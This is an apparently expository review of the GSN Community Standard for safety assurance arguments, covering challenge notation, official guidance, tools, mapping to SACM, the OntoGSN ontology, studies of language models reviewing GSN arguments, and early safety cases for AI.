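SCSC warns that it is easy to challenge sound evidence when the fault is in how an author uses it. In the control-system example, the same fault tree analysis, Sn2, supports the claims about hazards H2 and H3. Suppose the analysis is sound, but its figure for H2 holds only if an operator tests an alarm every day, and G5 claims that figure without the condition. The reviewer should challenge the link from G5 to Sn2, because a cross on Sn2 itself would also remove the support for the claim about H3, which has no such fault.

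Joint support makes some challenges awkward. G1 rests on G2 and G3 with no strategy between them, and a reviewer may doubt that the two are enough. The notation doesn't allow a challenge to both links at once, so the reviewer has to edit the author's argument by inserting a strategy, and then challenge that strategy. A claim point, by contrast, can sit across both links. If two solutions jointly support a goal, the reviewer would need to add goals as well as a strategy, because a strategy can't lead to a solution.

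The inconsistencies in terminology that the ACWG acknowledges in its footnotes also affect what a challenge targets. In the standard's advice on review, "undercutting" means attacking the reasoning. For example, someone may infer that a driver travelling at 80 mph is breaking the speed limit. If the vehicle is on a private road, that undercuts the inference, even though the speed is correct. In the advice on the dialectic extension, undercutting means challenging something with direct evidence, even if the target is a claim. The first meaning is more useful to a reviewer deciding what to challenge.

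### Four challenges to one argument

The boxes in the standard's main example contain labels instead of claims, so the example shows how the symbols work but not how to judge a real dispute. The example begins with four challenges, three of which receive a successful reply.

| Target | Challenge | Reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal G2 | Counter-claim CG1 | Evidence against the link from CG1 to G2 | G2 stands |
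| Goal G5 | Counter-evidence CSn2 | Counter-claim against CSn2 | G5 stands |
| Evidence Sn3 | Counter-claim CG3 | Counter-evidence against CG3 | Sn3 stands |
| Strategy S2, which links G7 and G8 to G4 | Counter-claim CG4 | None | S2 is defeated |

The reply in the first row leaves CG1 itself alone. CG1 may be true, but it doesn't count against G2.

With S2 defeated, G7 and G8 no longer give enough support to G4. The ACWG supposes that experts still consider G4 true, so G4 gets no cross, but its author has to find new support for it before finishing the argument. Experts judge how far a defeat spreads, and the ACWG suggests recording the reasons in the text accompanying the diagram.

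A smaller example raises a problem with the logic. Three goals, G2, G3 and G4, support G1, and counter-evidence defeats G4. The ACWG judges that G1 is still valid, with weaker support. Under the core rules, however, the diagram asserted only

(G2 ∧ G3 ∧ G4) → G1

Without G4, this gives no reason to accept G1. The author needs a different inference,

(G2 ∧ G3) → G1

which the original diagram doesn't contain. In explaining the judgement, the ACWG compares the supporting goals to arguments about the product, the process and experience in the field, each of which adds some weight. That is a reasonable description of how people use evidence, but the core notation has no way to draw it.

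The meaning of a cross also depends on the team's process. In the main example, a challenge defeats its target as soon as someone records it, and a successful reply removes the cross. The ACWG permits other processes, including one in which the team considers the doubt first. A cross could mean an unanswered objection in one company's diagrams and a settled refutation in another's.

Teams can keep the challenges in the finished argument, including doubts they have decided to accept, or store them in a separate module or a hidden layer. Hiding the challenges makes the chart easier to read, but readers are more likely to miss them.

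### Advice on bias and review

The standard's informative introduction recommends examining arguments critically, preferably with a dialectic approach, but the normative rules don't require anyone to look for counter-evidence. An author can follow every rule and produce a goal structure with no challenges in it, and a reader can't tell from the diagram whether reviewers looked for problems and found none or didn't look at all.

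The guidance that the ACWG published in August 2021 deals more directly with authors' habits. It quotes a proposal by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson that certification should try to show that a system is unsafe. The ACWG worries that this would merely replace a positive bias with a negative one, and suggests redefining an assurance case as an unbiased case for both the safe and the unsafe characteristics of a system. An assurance case that can't support its top claim would then still succeed, because readers would learn that nobody has shown the system to be safe.

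The proposal hasn't changed the group's definitions. Earlier in the same document, SCSC defines an assurance case as an artefact that supports the contention that its top-level claim holds. The standard's definition, from three months earlier, requires a "compelling" argument.

The guidance also describes several biases that authors may not notice in themselves. For example, people who have spent years on a safety case may dismiss a rise in failures in service because it contradicts their calculations. To counter these biases, the ACWG suggests that authors ask colleagues "Why am I wrong?" instead of "Am I right?", and that managers encourage disagreement. Independent assessors, customers and regulators can also write their own counter-arguments. This may be more effective than self-criticism, which the ACWG acknowledges authors find hard.

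Challenges, like confidence arguments, can continue indefinitely. The guidance describes a method in which reviewers apply a fixed list of guidewords to every part of the argument and stop when they have used them all. Whether they have done enough by then depends on how complete the list is.

There is little evidence yet that any of this catches more mistakes. The ACWG describes the use of dialectics in assurance cases as "relatively immature", with few public examples. It cites a study of two accidents involving new technologies in which a dialectic approach could have revealed some of the weaknesses in time, but the researchers already knew that each system had failed. It also cites engineers who used a related method, eliminative argumentation, on seven automotive, rail and industrial control systems. They suggested that looking for doubts increased confidence in a case, which isn't the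 same as finding more of its errors. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found little empirical support for the benefits of safety cases in general.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, still lists confirmation bias among the weaknesses of current practice, along with safety cases written after the fact or treated as paperwork. Hawkins helped to devise the separate confidence argument and contributed to the standard, but now expects better processes to help more than new notations or tools. In the proposed method, safety case authors look for ways the system may be unsafe.

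## How the standard has been used, 2011 to 2026

Engineers can draw arguments in GSN without consulting the Community Standard, or consult it and follow only some of its rules. A requirement to produce a safety case is also not a requirement to use GSN. For example, ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, requires a safety case, but a carmaker could write one in prose.

### Official guidance

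UK military projects may use GSN in any safety or environmental case but don't have to, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*. The ministry warns readers not to regard other approaches as "improper or inferior". It recommends drawing the diagram early in a project, when many claims still rest on assumptions, and replacing the assumptions with evidence as testing proceeds. It also cautions that GSN can give a false impression of rigour, because reviewers find it harder to notice what an argument omits than to check what it contains.

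The ministry ranks types of argument in rough order of merit. Deterministic arguments such as formal proofs come first, then statistical estimates, then independent reviews. Indirect arguments, such as those about the process developers followed, come last. By this ranking, the software branch of the control-system example has the weakest kind of support, since it relies on process records.

The ministry contributed to version 1 of the standard but omits the standard from its reading list, which includes Kelly's 1997 paper on a six-step method for developing goal structures, some case studies and Adelard's software. The guidance also counts assumptions as a kind of evidence, but the standard does not. So the ministry has accepted the notation, but there is little sign that it expects projects to follow the standard.

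The standard has a firmer place in ISO's *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security* (2025), a technical specification for hospitals and for manufacturers of medical devices and health software. ISO doesn't prescribe one approach to assurance cases, but it adopts Kelly's six-step method and cites version 3 as a source for it. The specification has sections on GSN's six elements and two links, a chapter on developing an argument in GSN, and an annex with an assurance case pattern for AI. Its only normative reference is another ISO standard, on the principles of health software, so the GSN standard's rules don't become requirements just by being cited.

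Some of the definitions also differ. In GSN a solution refers to evidence, but ISO defines it as a reference to an artefact "that points to a technical implementation", although elsewhere it treats solutions as evidence. ISO also defines confidence as a proposition that is true or false, which is probably a mistake because that definition would suit a claim. A hospital and a manufacturer could therefore exchange diagrams with the same shapes and read them differently.

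### Tools and the extensions they support

*An implementation of GSN community standard* (2013) describes how Matsuno and Yamamoto added modules, away goals and a function for filling in patterns, all from version 1 of the standard, to D-Case Editor, a program for drawing GSN diagrams. They found the standard ambiguous enough in places to allow several designs, so two tools could both follow it and still behave differently.

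Five years later, Denney and Pai (2018), in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, found that most tools still left people to do the work by hand, and they might fill in a pattern by copying and pasting. Denney and Pai thought the tools' lack of a formal basis had held back automation, and blamed this partly on the informal notations. They developed NASA's AdvoCATE, which automates some of this work.

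AdvoCATE is one of eight programs on the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Tools* list, last updated in May 2025. The table also includes later changes to gsn2x, a free program that draws diagrams from text files.

| Tool | Reported support for GSN |
|---|---|
| AdvoCATE | Core, patterns and modules |
| ASCE | All of version 3, with modules in a paid plug-in |
| Astah System Safety | GSN, but the version is unclear |
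| D-Case Editor | Apparently the notation in Kelly's thesis |
| gsn2x | Core, claim points and challenges, with some of the module rules |
| NOR-STA | Core, with some of the pattern and module rules |
| safeTbox | Core, modules and claim points |
| Socrates | Core, with a different notation for challenges |

Most of the descriptions come from the tools' makers, and the club states that a listing doesn't validate conformance. Only ASCE, which Adelard sells, is described as supporting all of version 3. The entry for D-Case Editor suggests that the tool hasn't been updated since 2011, although Matsuno and Yamamoto reported their additions in 2013. Perhaps they never released the prototype.

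Software support for the extensions has grown slowly. Sorokos, whose institute develops safeTbox, wrote that the program had supported version 2 of the standard for years and had added claim points from version 3. The developer of gsn2x did not originally plan to include challenges or patterns. According to gsn2x's *History*, requests for both at an SCSC event in York in 2025 led to version 4.0 of the program.

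Tools can enforce many of the structural rules. gsn2x's *Basic usage* lists automatic checks for duplicate identifiers, circular support, and goals that have no support and aren't marked as undeveloped. Another check finds elements that are marked as defeated even though nothing challenges them. But gsn2x departs from the standard by requiring identifiers to be unique across all modules, whereas version 3 requires this only within each module. It also treats every element as public, so a supplier can't restrict what other modules may cite.

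### Translating GSN into SACM

Companies that use different tools need a common format for exchanging arguments. The Object Management Group (OMG), a software standards body, publishes the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) for this purpose. SACM specifies how a program can store claims, reasoning, evidence and the relationships between them. Some contributors to version 3 of the GSN standard also worked on SACM. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021) defines GSN's data model by extending and constraining SACM.

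Much of the translation is simple. In the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Relationship of GSN to SACM*, a goal becomes a claim, and a solution becomes a reference to an artefact, such as a test report. Assumptions and justifications become claims with special labels. The arrows reverse, because a GSN arrow runs from a claim to its support and a SACM relationship runs from the support to the claim.

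Strategies are more difficult because a GSN strategy can sit between a goal and its supporting goals, whereas reasoning in SACM can't connect directly to claims. A program converting GSN to SACM has to join the claims and attach the strategy to the relationship between them.

```
GSN     G2 -> S1 -> G4, G5, G6
SACM    G4, G5, G6 -> G2        (S1 attached to the arrow)
```

Context also causes problems in translation. The club's mapping turns a contextual statement into a claim that needs no support, and a contextual reference into a pointer to an artefact. A translator therefore has to decide which kind each context is, though authors can leave this open in a diagram.

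The Object Management Group acknowledges in a proposed annex to version 2.4 of its *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* that GSN and the metamodel don't correspond one to one. Its mapping between the two also differs from the Safety-Critical Systems Club's.

| GSN | SCSC's mapping | OMG's proposed mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Reasoning attached to an inference | An element that inferences can connect to |
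| Context | A claim or a reference to an artefact | An artefact |
| Link to an assumption | A contextual relationship | An inference |

The OMG's treatment of assumptions is arguably closer to the logic of GSN, in which an assumption joins the premises of an argument. But the annex also states that every GSN relationship is binary, connecting only two elements. A tool that stored the two arrows below G1 separately could lose the assertion that G2 and G3 together establish G1.

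The OMG recommends storing assurance cases in SACM and using GSN, if at all, only to display them. It argues that SACM can represent every concept in GSN and make finer distinctions. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) follow this arrangement in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*. Their method converts software requirements into statements that verification programs can check, then adds the results to the assurance case as evidence. They use SACM to trace each claim to its evidence, but display the argument in GSN because practitioners know it better. *A Visual Notation for the Representation of Assurance Cases using SACM* proposes symbols for SACM itself, which would make GSN unnecessary even for display.

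A team that uses only GSN benefits from storing it directly, because the file contains the same elements as the diagram and nobody has to choose between two mappings. SACM is probably better when an argument must move between notations or when software needs detailed links to evidence.

### A version that software can query

In *OntoGSN*, Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues (2025) formalised GSN itself as an ontology, a formal description of a subject's categories and relationships that software can search and reason about. They went through version 3 of the standard three times, sentence by sentence, and turned its normative text into 468 assertions and 58 rules. Of the assertions, 152 cover the core notation and 270 cover the four extensions. The remaining 46 are mostly data about the ontology.

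Engineers can use OntoGSN to find which goals lack evidence, which solutions are more than 180 days old, or which parts of an argument a challenge affects. A converter lets them import arguments from ASCE.

The rules also spread the effects of a failure through an argument. One of them is, in simplified form:

```
IF    A is an assumption
AND   A is not true
AND   B is in the context of A
THEN  B is not true
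```

No rule makes B true because A is true. This is sensible, since an argument usually has several premises and one true premise isn't enough to establish its conclusion. But the rule for falsity is too strong. A false premise removes a reason to believe the conclusion without making it false. For example, hazard H2 might still be as rare as G5 claims even if nobody carried out the daily alarm tests assumed in the figure. In the standard's own example of a defeated strategy, experts still treat the goal above it as true.

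A parallel rule makes B invalid if the assumption is invalid. This rule is easier to defend, because Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues use "validity" to mean the argument's soundness, and a sound argument can't have a false premise.

OntoGSN doesn't check the grammar or meaning of the statements inside the symbols, so an author could put two claims in one goal, or write nonsense, without breaking a rule. The developers loaded a sample argument into reasoning software, which found no contradictions. This is evidence that the ontology is consistent, but a poor argument could pass the same test.

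Researchers can check more of the reasoning if they restrict what an argument may contain. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, treat a GSN argument as a tree. This is narrower than the standard, where one solution can support several goals, as Sn2 does in the control-system example. Their method uses argument templates with conditions that guarantee a sound step. For example, to show that a property P holds for everything in a set S, an author can divide S into smaller sets X₁ to Xₙ and argue that P holds throughout each one. The step is sound if

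S ⊆ X₁ ∪ X₂ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ

The smaller sets must cover all of S. If S is a list of hazards, checking this condition would show whether the author had left a listed hazard out of the argument, but not whether the list itself was missing one.

### Language models as reviewers

Software can also attempt the parts of a review that depend on meaning. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to review four published GSN arguments about a pain-relief pump, an instant messaging server and two vehicle systems. The models worked from text versions of the diagrams.

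The researchers took their four criteria from the GSN standard's advice on review. A reviewer should check that the argument is comprehensible, that its structure follows the rules, that its wording and documents are clear enough, and that it withstands criticism. The team tried three kinds of prompt and ran every combination five times, which produced

4 models × 4 arguments × 4 criteria × 3 prompts × 5 runs = 960 reviews

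One of the researchers rated all 960 for detail, coherence and usefulness, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The table gives the averages over all three measures.

| Model | Basic prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Steps and an example review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

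Step-by-step instructions helped every model, but they improved detail more than usefulness. With them, average scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.05 for detail and from 1.55 to 3.95 for usefulness. For instance, the models often flagged documents as missing when the researchers hadn't supplied them.

The models also rated the arguments, and their ratings agreed about as often as chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15.

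Duplicate identifiers caused some mistakes. The pump argument has two goals called G3. One claims that the designers have mitigated overinfusion and has no support. The other makes the same claim about underinfusion and has support, but Gemini reported that both goals lacked it. GPT-4.1 found all five duplicated identifiers in one of its reviews, but no model found them all consistently. An ordinary program such as gsn2x can find every duplicate, so it would make sense to run one first and use language models for questions about meaning.

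Because the study had no agreed list of the faults in each argument, it can't show what share of real faults the models found, or how many of their objections were wrong. All four models also date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Researchers have also used language models to write GSN arguments. In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) compared arguments written by GPT-4o with human ones from two earlier studies. They could pair 99% of the human elements with generated ones in one dataset and 75% in the other. Agreement on the links between elements was much lower, at 0.18 and 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

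Ikhwantri and Marijan concluded that the model reproduced content more reliably than structure, but both findings have weaknesses. Their definition of a pair sets no minimum similarity, so the high percentages may include poor matches. The original datasets had no links for the generated arguments, so the researchers had GPT-4o add the links later, and some of the structural errors may come from that step.

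### Evidence from practice

There appears to be no published survey of how many engineers follow version 3 or use its extensions. An audit of finished diagrams would help, but companies often keep their assurance cases confidential. The public data that Ikhwantri and Marijan collected contained 217 GSN arguments written by language models and only seven by people.

Yu and colleagues found duplicate identifiers in two of the five human-written arguments they used, counting the one used as an example in their prompts. They describe unique identifiers as a core rule of GSN, but the rule was introduced in version 2 in 2018. Both arguments appeared in 2017, so neither broke the standard as it stood then.

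Yan and colleagues describe an adapted version of the control-system example in which the strategy about integrity levels sits below the goal that hazard H1 has been eliminated. The standard puts that strategy below the goal about software development. This may be only a slip in the text, but it changes the argument, because following the right development process doesn't show that a hazard has been eliminated.

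Evidence that GSN makes systems safer is also scarce. Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2018) searched for published empirical studies, including case studies, experiments and practitioner surveys, of how well engineers' usual methods reduce the hazards that software and control systems contribute to. They found none. This lack of evidence applies to safety practice in general, so it doesn't count against GSN in particular.

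The standard's supporters expect diagrams to make arguments easier to follow. The closest comparisons concern security risks. In experiments by Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi, master's students understood these risks better from tables than from an icon-based notation. The researchers then extended the comparison to 61 professionals and a diagram style with text labels. GSN's symbols contain whole statements, so the students' difficulty with icons may not apply to it. A direct test would give engineers the same safety argument in GSN, a table and prose, and count the planted faults they find in each.

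BlackBerry QNX, an industrial user that makes operating systems for cars and other embedded products, criticises GSN for having no way to quantify confidence. It accepts that numbers can mislead, since rough guesses such as 60% and 75% can produce a figure with many meaningless decimal places. But without numbers, engineers can't calculate which uncertain piece of evidence matters most to the conclusion. The company also cites evidence that GSN encourages confirmation bias. Version 3's challenge symbols address that objection, but not the lack of numbers.

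### Safety cases for AI

Most of the AI examples come from researchers and standards writers. The study by Yu and colleagues includes a 38-element argument about the part of Baidu's Apollo driving software that predicts where other road users will go. They cite a 2023 edition of the GSN standard. No such edition exists, but their account of challenges matches version 3. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues cite version 3 and use OntoGSN to organise an argument that a large language model can withstand adversarial prompts.

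The OntoGSN example suits systems that change often. An engineer can attach a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) as a challenge to the goal it threatens. OntoGSN can then list the affected parts of the argument and identify old test results, but someone still has to judge whether those results are good evidence about the current model.

A 2024 template by Goemans and colleagues sets out how to argue that a frontier AI model is incapable of certain cyberattacks. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues cite it as a sign that assurance cases have spread to frontier models. It isn't evidence that frontier developers have adopted the GSN standard, because they could equally present an assurance case in Claims-Argument-Evidence or prose.
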